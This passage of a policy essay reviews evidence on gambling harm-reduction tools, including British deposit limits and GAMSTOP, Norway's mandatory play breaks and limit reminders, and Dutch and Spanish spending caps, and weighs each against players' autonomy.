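All licensed online operators in Britain offer deposit limits, but only around one account in five has one, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. More than a third of those limits exceed £50,000. Some customers may have picked the largest figure available just to get past the screen.

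The other bet365 trial tested ways to make limits mean more to the people who set them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes how researchers invited 23,592 customers to set a limit and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw the ordinary screen. The second could also write the advice they would give someone else setting a limit, and the third could choose a reason for setting their own. Customers in those two groups later received their advice or reason by text message.

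Only 861 people (3.6%) set a limit, and significantly fewer did so in each of the message groups than in the group shown the ordinary screen. Deposits did not differ significantly between the groups, and there was very little sign of any change in stakes or losses. People in the message groups who did set a limit chose lower ones, but this may be because the extra questions put off those who were less committed.

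The Behavioural Insights Team suspects that the messages added friction, or made people uncomfortable by asking why they needed a limit. If so, the kind of obstacle that helps when people try to loosen a limit does harm when they try to set one. In earlier work for the same programme, the team removed steps from the sign-up process. More customers then used the tools, but their gambling didn't change.

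Reminding gamblers about deposit limits has a small effect. Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, analysed 26,560 customers of four Australian betting sites, who received either messages about deposit limits or nothing. Within five days of a message, 0.71% of the customers who got one had set a limit, compared with 0.08% of the others. This is a large relative increase, but only about six extra limits per thousand people. There was no clear difference between messages that were purely informative, mentioned that other people found limits useful, or stressed the benefit to the customer. All of these customers had already declined a limit, or had one and dropped it, so they were hard to persuade. The best predictor of setting a limit was having had one before.

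Heirene and Gainsbury also compared 153 people who set a limit with 153 who didn't. Among people who had gambled lightly or moderately, the limit-setters cut their average bet and their net losses by more. There was no significant difference among the heaviest gamblers, although the test had too few people to rule one out. This is the most encouraging result on losses in these studies, but people weren't randomly assigned to set a limit, so those who did may have been about to cut down anyway. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone had moved their betting to another site. An industry body, Responsible Wagering Australia, paid for part of the work.

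The timing of a prompt to set a limit appears to matter more than its wording. bet365 told the researchers that about half of its new customers set a limit when they register. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Experiments to explore renaming and mandating deposit limit tools* (2021) cites evidence from Finland that almost half of customers set one when prompted at registration, against fewer than one in ten without a prompt. At registration, customers have no losses to win back and are already filling in several forms, so one more question is little trouble.

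Since 31 October 2025, online operators in Britain have had to present setting a limit as the default choice at sign-up, so a customer who doesn't want one has to decline and then confirm that choice. Operators must also ask existing customers without a limit at least once a year whether they want to set one. They must provide an empty box for the amount, the format that produced the lowest typical limits in the bet365 trial. In *Changes to customer-led tools*, Williams (2025) writes that the Gambling Commission wants to "inform and empower consumers". The rules fit that aim fairly well, since they make everyone consider a limit but let customers decide whether to set one and how high it should be. The rules will almost certainly lead more customers to set limits, but the trials give much less reason to expect a large fall in losses.

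### Should the site suggest the amount?

Online gambling operators in Britain must ask customers to set a spending limit, but the rules don't specify an amount. The Behavioural Insights Team wants every customer to have a default limit.

In an October 2021 online experiment, 2,114 British adults imagined signing up to a gambling site, with no money at stake. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four screens and capped the amount they could enter at £500 a month.

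| Screen | Average monthly limit |
|---|---|
| Empty box, which people could skip | £77 |
| Empty box, which people had to fill in | £80 or £88 |
| £50 already set, with a box for changing it | £62 |
| £50 already set, with an email to customer service needed to raise it | £57 |

The team reported two figures for the compulsory box, £88 in its slides and £80 in its later article, but the conclusion is the same with either. Both defaults produced significantly lower limits than the optional box. The £77 for the optional box leaves out the 10% of people who skipped it and so had no limit, so the gap is probably a little wider than it looks.

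About 56% of people in both default groups said that the limit was not at all restrictive, almost the same as with the optional box. The Behavioural Insights Team takes this as a sign that defaults don't make people feel constrained. But 66% of people changed the £50 default when they could type over it, compared with only 22% when they had to email customer service. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so about two-thirds of the people in the email group who would have preferred a different figure seem to have kept £50 because changing it was a nuisance.

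They may not have cared much because the money was imaginary. A real gambler who wanted to deposit £200 might send the email straight away or go to another site. When the researchers asked what people would do on reaching a limit, 46% of those at higher risk of gambling problems said they would find another way to gamble, compared with 5% of gamblers with no sign of problems. The most popular way was to open an account with a different provider. One respondent who had worked in a casino described regulars swapping phones to use one another's accounts. The people whom the limit is meant to help therefore seem the most likely to gamble elsewhere, which is why the team also recommends a single limit across all operators.

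Players using new gambling machines in Britain will have to choose limits on time and losses at the start of a session or accept the default ones, which can be no higher than 20 minutes and £150 (Evans, 2026, *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards*). They can choose higher limits, up to 60 minutes and £450, but they can't play without a limit. The standards come into force in stages between March 2027 and October 2028. The limits apply from June 2027 to new Category B machines, a class that includes many of the slot machines in casinos, betting shops and arcades (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). These machines will also have to show players how much they have won or lost overall, and can't have features that speed up play.

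Existing machines are exempt, so for some years a player who dislikes the new limits may be able to move to an older machine in the same room. Unlike with an online deposit limit, the player can't choose a figure above the £450 maximum. How much this maximum restrains players will depend on how soon they can start another session. Norway and the Netherlands have gone further with spending ceilings.

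### When a limit replaces a full block

Banks can partly solve the problem of multiple gambling accounts, because a gambler often pays several operators from the same current account. Most large British banks let customers block all gambling payments, typically with a 48-hour wait before the block lifts. Very few offer a spending limit. If more banks added one, people who need the block might choose the limit instead.

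The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 6,049 British adults who gamble used a mock banking app as if it were their own, so their choices were hypothetical. Some saw only a gambling block, while the rest also saw one of four versions of a monthly spending limit.

Among people at little or no risk of gambling harm, 22% turned on the block when it was the only tool. When a limit was also offered, between 34% and 39% used one tool or the other. So the limit attracted people who would otherwise have used no tool.

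People at moderate or high risk responded quite differently. When the block was the only tool, 37% chose it. When they could also choose a limit, the share choosing the block fell to between 17% and 21%, and the share using either tool hardly changed. Roughly half of the people who would have blocked all their gambling seem to have picked a limit instead.

This might not be bad for all of them. Someone who keeps to £30 a month is in little danger, and may stick with that for longer than with a total ban. But when the app suggested no figure, higher-risk people set a median limit of £90. When it suggested £30, their median limit was between £30 and £48, depending on the version, although a few people still set very large limits. Whether the swap does harm would depend on how many of them kept to the limit, which an experiment with imaginary payments can't show.

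About 80% of participants could say what the block did, but fewer than half could say what the limit did, so some people who chose the limit may have misunderstood it. Both tools should be explained properly. Hiding the limit so that more people take the block would be wrong, because a competent adult may reasonably want to gamble a little.

### Self-exclusion and GAMSTOP

People in Britain who want to stop gambling online completely can join GAMSTOP, a free national register. They give details such as their name, date of birth and address, and choose a period of six months, one year or five years. Every online operator with a British licence must then refuse to let them gamble. They can't cancel before the period ends. After that, the block stays until they ask GAMSTOP to remove it and wait another 24 hours.

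A deposit limit applies to only one account. GAMSTOP blocks a gambler from every licensed site with one request, which they can't undo when they most want to bet. This prevents them from opening an account with another licensed operator, the easiest way around the limit in the 2021 experiment.

People on the GAMSTOP register can still find ways to gamble. Unlicensed sites abroad don't check the register, and some advertise this to British gamblers. A person can also use a partner's account, or sign up with altered details that the check may miss. GAMSTOP doesn't cover betting shops, casinos or arcades, which have their own exclusion schemes. These depend partly on staff recognising excluded customers, and operators don't always run them properly. Evans (2026), in *Adult gaming centre operator fined £150,000 for self-exclusion failings*, reports that the Gambling Commission fined Holland Park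 Leisure, a company with three arcades.

People with more serious problems are probably more likely to want this kind of lockout. In the banking experiment, the block on its own appealed to 37% of higher-risk gamblers and 22% of the others. This difference also makes self-exclusion hard to evaluate. Many people sign up after an unusually bad month, and some would have gambled less the next month anyway. Surveys of registered users can show that they gamble less than before, but not how much of the drop is due to the register. People who have moved to an unlicensed site may also be reluctant to admit it.

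A trial that randomly turned away people who had asked for a lockout would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead randomly choose whom to invite to register with GAMSTOP, much as Heirene and Gainsbury did with messages about limits, and then follow everyone's spending through bank records. They would need far more than 0.71% of those invited to accept. For now, the case for GAMSTOP rests mainly on its design, which is sound because even when a lockout has gaps, gamblers have to search for them.

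### How the three measures answer the autonomy questions

| Question | Opt-in limit | Default limit | Self-exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own | At first, that of whoever chose the figure | The user's own, at least on the day they register |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | Very easily at the start; raising it later takes a day | In seconds if they can type over it, less easily if they must write to someone | Freely before they register, and not at all until the period ends |
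| Is it open about itself? | Yes, though many people may misunderstand it | Yes, if the screen explains who chose the figure and why | Yes |
| Whom does it catch? | People who ask, and for a shorter time those who lose most | Everyone who signs up | Only people who ask |
| Are they competent adults? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some will register in distress |

Opt-in limits do well on every question, but their effect is weak. The old bet365 menu also shows that an operator can influence a voluntary choice without removing any option. If a list that runs to £100,000 roughly doubles the limits people set, the operator has partly determined those limits. The empty box leads to lower limits and gives people more control, so protection and autonomy don't conflict in that case.

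A suggested default limit of £50 that a person can type over is a fairly harmless nudge if the screen explains where the figure came from. Requiring an email to raise it adds friction, and the drop from 66% to 22% suggests that this mostly holds back people who want a different limit. The 24-hour wait is easy to defend when someone chose the limit, because it protects their own plan, but a customer who merely failed to notice a default has made no plan. Operators that use default amounts should therefore let people change the figure freely the first time, and apply the wait only after they have chosen or confirmed a limit.

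Self-exclusion is the most restrictive measure, but it is easier to defend than a default that is hard to change because it applies only to people who request it. The main risk is that the request is impulsive. A gambler who signs up for five years after losing a month's pay may be no calmer than one who raises a deposit limit in the same state. But a needless exclusion only deprives someone of a pastime for a while, and anyone who is unsure can choose six months instead. A five-year lockout from most other products would be harder to justify, especially if the person had friends there or had grown attached to the product.

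Voluntary limits should not be relevant to children, because British law bars under-18s from licensed online gambling and from casinos, but some gamble anyway. The Behavioural Insights Team's report on the anchoring trial gives the number of 11- to 16-year-olds with a gambling problem as 55,000. A teenager who bets through an older brother's account is subject only to the limits the brother has set, so age checks and control of shared accounts matter much more for this group than the design of a deposit screen.

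## Forced breaks and spending reminders for gamblers in Norway

British gamblers mostly decide for themselves whether to limit their play. In Norway, the state-owned operator Norsk Tipping also forces customers to take a break after about an hour of continuous online gambling. In 2020 the company let researchers randomly vary the length of this break, so there is good evidence on the effect of longer breaks.

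### How the break works

At the time of the experiment, a pop-up appeared after 60 minutes of play with a 90-second countdown, during which the player couldn't gamble. Everyone plays through a personal account, so players can't avoid the break by switching devices. Norsk Tipping lengthened the break to 15 minutes for its online casino-type games in December 2020, at first as a temporary measure (Sletten, 2021, *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges*). Norwegian regulations now require a break of at least 15 minutes after an hour of play on KongKasino, the company's online casino.

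*Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), an order from the national gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, describes a Norsk Tipping customer who played for nearly two hours without the break required after an hour of play. The software didn't count a 43-minute bonus round as play, so it treated the round as a break. Norsk Tipping withdrew the two games with this fault, but in some others a long run of bonus spins could still be counted as a break. The company objected that the regulations don't define an hour of play. Lotteritilsynet answered that all active play counts, including bonus rounds, and that the purpose of the rule is a real pause. It gave the company until 15 November 2026 to fix the problem, with a fine of 15,000 kroner for each day after that.

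### What the researchers varied

In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) studied 21,129 online players who had at least one break between 17 April and 21 May 2020. They randomly assigned each player to one of eight groups. One group, with about 60% of the players, kept the usual 90-second break. Three groups had a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with a new button for logging out. Three more had the same breaks and button but also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. The last group saw this feedback during a 90-second break with no countdown, so they didn't know how long the break would last.

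Every group had some kind of break, so the experiment can compare long breaks with short ones but can't show whether a 90-second break is better than none.

The table gives the results for the groups without feedback. The extra wait is the time between the end of the break and a person's next bet.

| Break | Median extra wait | Extra wait exceeded after a quarter of breaks | Median change in amount bet, hour after return against hour before break |
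|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20% |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17% |

Including the break itself, gamblers typically stayed away for about 21 minutes with the longest break and 2 minutes with the shortest. The difference was therefore larger than the extra minutes the company imposed, but the effect was still modest for most people. Only 0.9% of breaks were followed by an absence of more than a day.

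Feedback on money won and lost did not significantly change how long people stayed away, whatever the length of the break. The logout button lengthened the extra wait by an estimated 24%, and removing the countdown lengthened it by 66%.

The researchers counted each of the 156,989 breaks as a separate observation, even though one player had 306 of them. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap between 90 seconds and 15 minutes is far too big for this to matter, but the effect of the logout button is less certain.

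### Did people gamble less?

In every group, the median amount bet was 17% to 23% lower in the hour after return than in the hour before the break. The experiment can't show whether the breaks caused this drop, because there was no group without a break. People who have just played for an hour are often in an unusually heavy session, so the next hour would tend to be lighter anyway. Hopfgartner and colleagues offer this effect, called regression to the mean, as a likely explanation. In the *Research review* for IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, the research organisation Greo nonetheless interprets the drop as a sign that breaks may help people reduce excessive wagering.

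The more reliable comparison, between groups, shows that the length of the break had almost no effect on how much people bet once they returned. In an earlier laboratory study of 141 students, an 8-minute break increased the craving to gamble more than a 3-minute one did, and some researchers feared that frustrated players would bet more after a break. No group in Norway bet more by the median measure, though after about a quarter of breaks people bet at least 18% more than before.

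The paper doesn't report how much each group lost over the whole five weeks. Someone who plays for an hour, waits 20 minutes and plays for another hour has gambled as much as someone who plays for two hours without stopping. The number of breaks jumped on 1 May, which the researchers attribute partly to heavy players who had used up their monthly limits and could start again. For these players, a pause may only delay the same losses by a few days.

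*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the experiment, gives somewhat better evidence of a reduction. Players with longer breaks were more likely to stop for the day. The analysis also separated "hurried" players, who before the experiment had typically resumed about ten seconds after a break, from "unhurried" ones, who had typically taken about 84 seconds. The 15-minute break increased this extra wait by 1,863% for hurried players and 966% for unhurried ones. The hurried players' percentage is larger only because they started from ten seconds, and they still came back sooner than the unhurried players.

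Most of the effect disappeared when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only people who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks kept a significant part of it. They waited 60% to 66% longer than before, which is six to seven seconds more for someone who used to wait ten seconds.

About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the experiment, so the longer breaks didn't drive customers away. But the researchers couldn't see whether anyone had spent the 15 minutes gambling on another site, which a forced break might lead players to do.

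### A message at 80% of the limit

Norsk Tipping's customers must choose a monthly loss limit before they can play its riskier online games. They pick the amount themselves, below a ceiling that applies to everyone. When their losses pass 80% of their own limit, the company sends a message with a link showing how much they have left.

*The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) examined 54,002 players who had set a limit, of whom 7,884 received at least one reminder between January and March 2017. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it matched recipients with similar players who had received no reminder. Matched players had to be of the same sex and age group, play the same types of game, and have total bets and a "theoretical loss" within 10% of the recipient's. Theoretical loss is the amount someone would lose on average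 given the odds of the games they played. The study found matches for 4,692 recipients, with an average of 17 matches each.

They then compared gambling in May to July with gambling in January to March. For 64% of recipients, theoretical loss fell more, or rose less, than the average for their matches, and for 63% the same was true of the amount bet. The researchers assumed that both figures would be 50% if the message had no effect. Recipients' theoretical loss still rose by an average of 10%, compared with 55% for the matched players, so the message may have slowed an increase.

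This evidence is much weaker than that from the break experiment. Random assignment makes groups similar on average even in respects that nobody measured, whereas matching does so only in the respects that researchers choose, and here they didn't match people on the limit itself. For example, if two 40-year-old women bet the same amount on the same games, one might get a message because she set her limit at 1,000 kroner, while the other doesn't because she set hers at 4,000. The first woman may already have been more determined to control her spending, and might have done so without a message. The researchers also matched players on theoretical loss, but the messages went to people who had actually lost money, so recipients may have had worse luck and been put off by it.

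Another problem with the 50% benchmark is that a few large bets can raise the average above what most players bet. Suppose four players receive no message, and three bet 100 kroner while the fourth bets 500. Their average is 200, so three of the four are below average even though nothing has influenced them. Gambling data contain many players like the fourth, so researchers who compare individuals with group averages should expect more than half to look restrained. Comparing the average increases of 10% and 55% avoids this problem, but the two groups may still differ in motivation or luck.

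Matching can also make a measure look harmful. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes an earlier study of Norsk Tipping's gambling terminals, in which people who had a 90-second break spent more over the next 24 hours than matched players who had none. But the matched players had all chosen to stop just before the hour was up, so they may well have been less eager to gamble in the first place.

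The reminder study found no significant effect among the 10% of recipients who lost the most, where the two figures were 52% and 51%. Player-tracking software rated 23% of this group as high-risk, compared with 3% of all matched recipients. The researchers found no match for 40% of recipients, who tended to bet more, so the results leave out many of the heaviest gamblers.

Norsk Tipping could answer the question by withholding the message from a random half of the players who reach 80%. Randomised trials of other messages have been discouraging. *Safer Gambling Messaging Project evaluation (phase II)*, by Jacob, Larkin and Lawrence, describes a British trial in which the bookmaker Betfred sent customers safer-gambling messages by email, text or account inbox. The messages had no effect on deposits or playing time, but they weren't tied to a limit customers had chosen.

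### Pop-ups that people dismiss

Pop-ups during play have a better reputation, mainly because of laboratory studies. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. The effect was 0.51 for behaviour, such as money bet or games played, and 0.41 for thoughts, such as mistaken beliefs about the odds. Psychologists conventionally call effects of this size medium.

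Fourteen of the papers described only laboratory studies, often with students. The size of the effect also varied widely between studies, and a large *g* can correspond to a very small change. In one of the few studies with real customers, an online casino added a pop-up after 1,000 slot games in a row. The number of sessions ending at that point rose from 5 of 4,220 before the change to 45 of 4,205 afterwards, an increase of about one session in every hundred. Bjørseth and colleagues count this among the effects larger than 1.

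Messages about a person's own play, such as a notice that they had reached their limit, tended to work better than general facts about gambling. The analysis is of limited use for judging the effect of interruption, because some studies compared messages with a plain pause. It also doesn't establish how far people stop responding to a warning they have seen many times (habituation). Only two of the papers included follow-ups, at one week and two weeks.

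Two randomised experiments with 14,153 customers of Danish gambling sites are more informative. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior?* (2023) describes four kinds of message that players could easily dismiss: a "reality check" showing wins and losses after each hour of play, tips on healthy gambling, a warning about high activity and a fortnightly summary. None had a significant effect on the amount staked, the time spent or the number of bets, even among the quarter of players who had staked the most.

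All the players had been getting reality checks before the experiments, and one group in each experiment stopped getting them. Their gambling didn't change significantly, which is consistent with people having learned to click the message away. But the newer messages failed too, so habituation probably isn't the only reason. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority suspects that an unobtrusive pop-up is unlikely to work on a site already full of information and built to hold attention. The laboratory results probably overstate the effect of a dismissible message on people who see it every week and are playing with their own money.

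Much of this research has links to the industry. Griffiths co-authored the reminder study, the meta-analysis and both papers on the break experiment. According to the disclosure in the meta-analysis, Griffiths's university receives research funding from Norsk Tipping, and Griffiths regularly consults for gaming companies. Auer is affiliated with neccton, a company that makes player-protection software. In the Danish experiments, the operators randomised the players and supplied the data. These links don't show that the findings are wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the break experiment because its data are commercially sensitive and not public.

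### Why a longer break keeps people away

A forced break might work by interrupting automatic play, since people who gamble for a long time can become so absorbed that they start each new game without really deciding to. If interruption were enough, a 90-second break should do much of the good of a longer one. But half the time, people were betting again within about half a minute of the 90-second break ending.

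Information seems to matter even less. In Norway, adding feedback to the breaks had no detectable further effect, and the Danish messages, which came without a break, did not work. Information that compares people's spending with their own plan may be an exception, but the evidence for that comes from laboratory studies and the matched study.

The results best fit the idea that a longer break makes players decide again whether to gamble, since after 15 minutes they may have put down the phone. Longer breaks led more people to log out, and those who logged out generally stayed away longest, though they may have been the ones who already wanted to stop. The effect faded once the long breaks ended, which suggests that each break affected play that day but changed little about how people thought of gambling.

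Some of those decisions may not have involved much thought. During a fifteen-minute break, dinner may be ready or a friend may ring. People who had no countdown may have stayed away longer because they didn't notice that they could play again. The experiment can't separate reflection from distraction, but in both cases the player has to start again instead of just carrying on.

### How the break and the message answer the autonomy questions

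| Question | Short forced break | Message at 80% of the player's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | That of the state or the operator, though some players share it | The player's own, if they chose the amount with care |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | Nobody can skip it, but anyone can resume afterwards | By ignoring it |
| Is it open about itself? | Yes, if it shows the reason and the time left | Yes |
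| Whom does it catch? | Everyone who plays for an hour | Only players close to their limit |
| Are they competent adults? | Yes, though some may be too absorbed to judge well at that moment | Yes |

The spending reminder is hard to object to, but it probably helps the heaviest losers least. The forced break is paternalistic, but it can be defended because it takes little of players' time. Players in the experiment averaged seven breaks in five weeks, which at 15 minutes each would be just under two hours of waiting. Mill's exception for people in a state of "excitement or absorption" fits this case unusually well, since the break interrupts a long session and then leaves the choice to the player. These reasons justify a 15-minute break, but not a series of breaks so long that they amount to a ban.

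Removing the countdown kept gamblers away for longer, but it is harder to defend because it withheld information they would obviously want. An operator that wants longer absences should impose a longer break and tell gamblers how long it will last.

The participants in the break experiment were 47 years old on average, so its results are poor evidence about teenagers.

For adults, the break would be fairer if it interrupted fewer contented players. One European operator imposes an hour-long break on customers who make ten deposits in a day. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, reports that among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on the day of a break. Ten deposits in a day are a better sign of trouble than an hour of play, so a much longer break is easier to justify.

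## Spending ceilings for gamblers in the Netherlands and Norway

A spending ceiling can stop a gambler for the rest of the month, whereas a forced break lasts only a few minutes. The Netherlands and Norway both impose ceilings on adults who have not asked for one. Dutch operators can lift the ceiling for customers who can afford to lose more, but Norway's applies regardless of wealth.

### Two Dutch rules with one starting date

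Online gamblers in the Netherlands must set a deposit limit with each operator they use. Two more rules took effect on 1 October 2024, both with lower thresholds for players under 24.

The milder rule adds friction but still lets players set a higher limit. A player who wants a limit above €350 a month (€150 for under-24s) must contact the operator first. An email or online chat is enough, according to iGB Affiliate, and the player has to confirm that they know the risks. The Government of the Netherlands wrote in *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024) that this contact should "lift the player out of anonymity" and make them think more carefully.

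The stronger rule caps net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals). Kansspelautoriteit, the Dutch gambling regulator, explains in *Measurement of effects on online gambling* that if a player's net deposits with one operator pass €700 in a calendar month (€300 for under-24s), it expects the operator to block further deposits until the next month, unless the operator can assume that the player can afford them. *Online gambling in the Netherlands*, from Focus Gaming News, reports that a player who supplies proof of income can raise the cap to at most 30% of their net income.

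Under that formula, the check cannot raise the limit for anyone who takes home less than about €2,330 a month, because 30% of their income is less than €700. They can still deposit €700 without a check, which is nearly half the income of someone who takes home €1,500. The cap also applies to each operator separately, so a player with accounts at three operators can deposit €2,100.

### Far fewer very large losses

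The Kansspelautoriteit compared the months before and after the change, using records from 29 operators.

| Measure | Before October 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New players who set a limit above €350 (€150 for under-24s) | The vast majority | Under half |
| Players whose net deposits passed €700 (€300 for under-24s) | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Accounts that lost more than €1,000 in a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
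| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 (31% lower, by the regulator's calculation) |
| Share of licensed revenue from accounts that lost more than €1,000 | 74% | 21% |

SBC News' *Weerwind legacy cemented as KOA reforms prove successful* reports that the share of young adult players over the deposit threshold fell from 12% to 1.9%. The further drop by March 2025 may be due to enforcement, since the regulator had criticised operators in February for how they checked players' finances. If so, the cap works mainly because operators block deposits, and much less because players reflect on their spending.

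The table also implies that losses on the other accounts rose. Before the change, roughly €86 of the average €116 came from accounts that lost more than €1,000, and €30 came from the rest. Afterwards, about €17 came from accounts that lost more than €1,000 and €64 from the rest. Part of this rise came from heavy losers whom the cap stopped at €700, and the regulator found more accounts with losses of around €300 or €700 than before. Part of it may have come from people who spread their gambling over several accounts.

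### Loss per account and loss per player

One person can have accounts with several operators, so a 31% fall in the average loss per account doesn't mean the average person lost 31% less. The operators' records are pseudonymised, and the regulator can't link one person's accounts across firms. It estimates the number of people from a panel of about 6,000 Dutch residents who let software record the sites they visit. About 300 of them gamble online.

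Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026) gives both kinds of average for 2025, and they moved in opposite directions.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses at licensed sites | €600 million | €602 million |
| Accounts used in an average month | 1.29 million | 1.38 million |
| People who played at least once in the half-year | 850,000 | 810,000 |
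| Average monthly loss per account | €77 | €73 |
| Average monthly loss per player | €117 | €124 |

Total losses barely changed. The loss per account fell because the same money was spread over more accounts, and the loss per player rose because the estimated number of players fell by about 5%, which could easily be chance in a panel with 300 gamblers. Neither the per-account figure (€73) nor the per-player figure (€124) is therefore good evidence that people changed how much they gambled.

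The comparison with the period before the rules is more useful. In the first half of 2024, the average player lost €160 a month. Average losses were 27% below that level in the first half of 2025 and 22% below it in the second half. It is therefore fairer to say that players lost about a quarter less at licensed sites than to say they lost 31% less.

### What else changed

All licensed operators had to follow the new rules from the same day, so there is no unaffected group of players for comparison. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes at about the same time. The men's European football championship probably raised gambling in June 2024, which would make the later fall look larger. On the other hand, the data firm H2 Gambling Capital estimates that licensed online gambling in the EU grew by 11% in 2025, so the Dutch market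 might also have grown without the rules.

Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) records that the tax on gambling rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. Operators may respond to a higher tax with smaller bonuses, worse odds or less advertising. *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt* reports that three online firms announced they would leave the Dutch market, citing the tax as one reason. The tax increases can't explain the sudden drop in October 2024, three months before the first increase, but they could explain part of what followed, including any move to unlicensed sites.

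The comparison also can't separate the effects of the two rules. A player may have deposited less to avoid an email exchange about a higher limit, or because they hit the €700 block.

Researchers could get a better answer by comparing players just under 24 with players just over 24. A player's threshold rises from €300 to €700 on their 24th birthday, while the tax stays the same. If the younger group loses much less than the older one, and didn't before October 2024, the thresholds are probably the reason. Stricter advertising rules also end at 24, but they were in force before the thresholds.

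The evidence on harm is less encouraging than these figures about money. In a spring 2025 survey by the research firm Ipsos, 9% of Dutch online gamblers were at high risk of gambling problems, the same as a year earlier, while the share at moderate risk had risen from 9% to 11%. The number of people in treatment for gambling rose by about 10% in 2024. It rose again in 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). People often seek treatment years after their problems begin, so the increase doesn't mean that the rules failed. But nobody has yet shown that smaller losses led to less addiction or debt.

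### Where the money may have gone

As in Britain, a player who reaches the cap can move to another operator, licensed or not. At first the Kansspelautoriteit saw little sign of extra accounts. The average player used 2.5 accounts a month just after the rules began and 2.4 in early 2025. Its later estimates count the licensed sites a player used over a whole half-year. That average rose from 2.8 in late 2024 to 3.0 and then 3.2 in late 2025, when 21% of players used four or more sites and 60% used only one. The regulator suspects that some players are opening accounts to get round the cap.

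That seems likely, but the cap probably isn't the only cause. The number of accounts in use had already risen before the rules, from 1.00 million a month in late 2023 to 1.07 million in early 2024, while the number of players hardly changed, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2024). Accounts grew by the same 7% in the second half of 2025. Growth was faster in between, when players were first running into the cap.

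The move to unlicensed sites is much harder to measure, because their owners don't report to anyone. After the rules began, Google searches for the 100 largest illegal sites rose by 23%, from an average of 765,000 a month to 941,000. The regulator uses search volumes to estimate how much people lose at such sites. In its spring 2026 report, it put licensed firms' share of all online losses at 56% in the first half of 2025 and 53% in the second.

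A three-point fall is too small to rely on. The regulator dropped three illegal operators from the calculation because it suspected them of inflating their own search numbers. For early 2025, SBC News (2026) had reported a licensed share of about 49%, well below the later 56%. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator put the share for the whole of 2025 at about 59%, up from 54% in 2024. By that estimate, the licensed share rose in the first full year of the rules. The estimates have changed too much for us to tell yet whether the Dutch rules drove money to illegal sites.

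The estimates are also somewhat hard to reconcile. In late 2025 about 500,000 people a month played at licensed sites and 50,000 at unlicensed ones, including 20,000 who used both. If unlicensed sites took 47% of the money, they took about nine times as much per customer as licensed sites did. Some of that difference is believable, because more than a third of people who use illegal sites are high-risk gamblers. But the count of 50,000 is based on perhaps 30 panel members, and either that count or the 47% share could be badly wrong.

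The Dutch regulator has become less confident that its rules are not pushing gamblers elsewhere. In 2025 one of its officials said that "we don't really see the impact that was predicted", according to Vixio's *Dutch Affordability A Success, Claims Regulator*. In April 2026 its chair, Michel Groothuizen, wrote that the income check may well lead people to open another account or switch to illegal sites. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* quotes the post, in which he adds that illegal gambling is also growing in other European countries, helped by cryptocurrency and AI.

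People in the industry think the problem is bigger. Arjan Blok, chief executive of the gambling company Nederlandse Loterij, told a conference in 2025 that the black market was larger than people believed. *Dutch study finds rise in traffic to illegal gambling sites*, in Focus Gaming News, reports that KVA, an advisory board founded by the firm XY Legal Solutions, found more traffic to illegal sites after the limits began and warned that further restrictions on legal advertising could speed up the switch to them. Licensed operators gain if politicians believe this, because it supports looser rules, but the regulator's data are too poor to refute it.

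### One limit for all operators

Spain plans to deal with multiple accounts by adding up a player's deposits across all licensed operators. About 31% of its online gamblers use more than one operator. IMGL gives the example of someone with accounts at five firms and a daily limit of €600 at each, who could deposit €3,000 a day under the old rules. The government approved a joint limit in June 2026, due to start in March 2027. It will be €700 a day, €1,750 a week and €3,300 over four weeks, according to SBC News (2026).

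Spain's limit is a default that players can change or remove through a procedure with extra safeguards. It is also fairly high, not far from the €3,500 in monthly net deposits that a Dutch player with five accounts can make before every operator blocks them. The joint limit will mainly slow down people who deposit a great deal in a few days, and how much it restrains them will depend on how demanding the removal procedure is.

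The Dutch government also wants a joint limit, but with an income check for anyone who wants to exceed it. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid plans a central register, run by the regulator, and a three-step check.

1. Has a court placed the player's finances under someone else's control? If so, the limit stays.
2. Does the player have registered payment arrears, for example at the national credit registry? If so, the limit stays.
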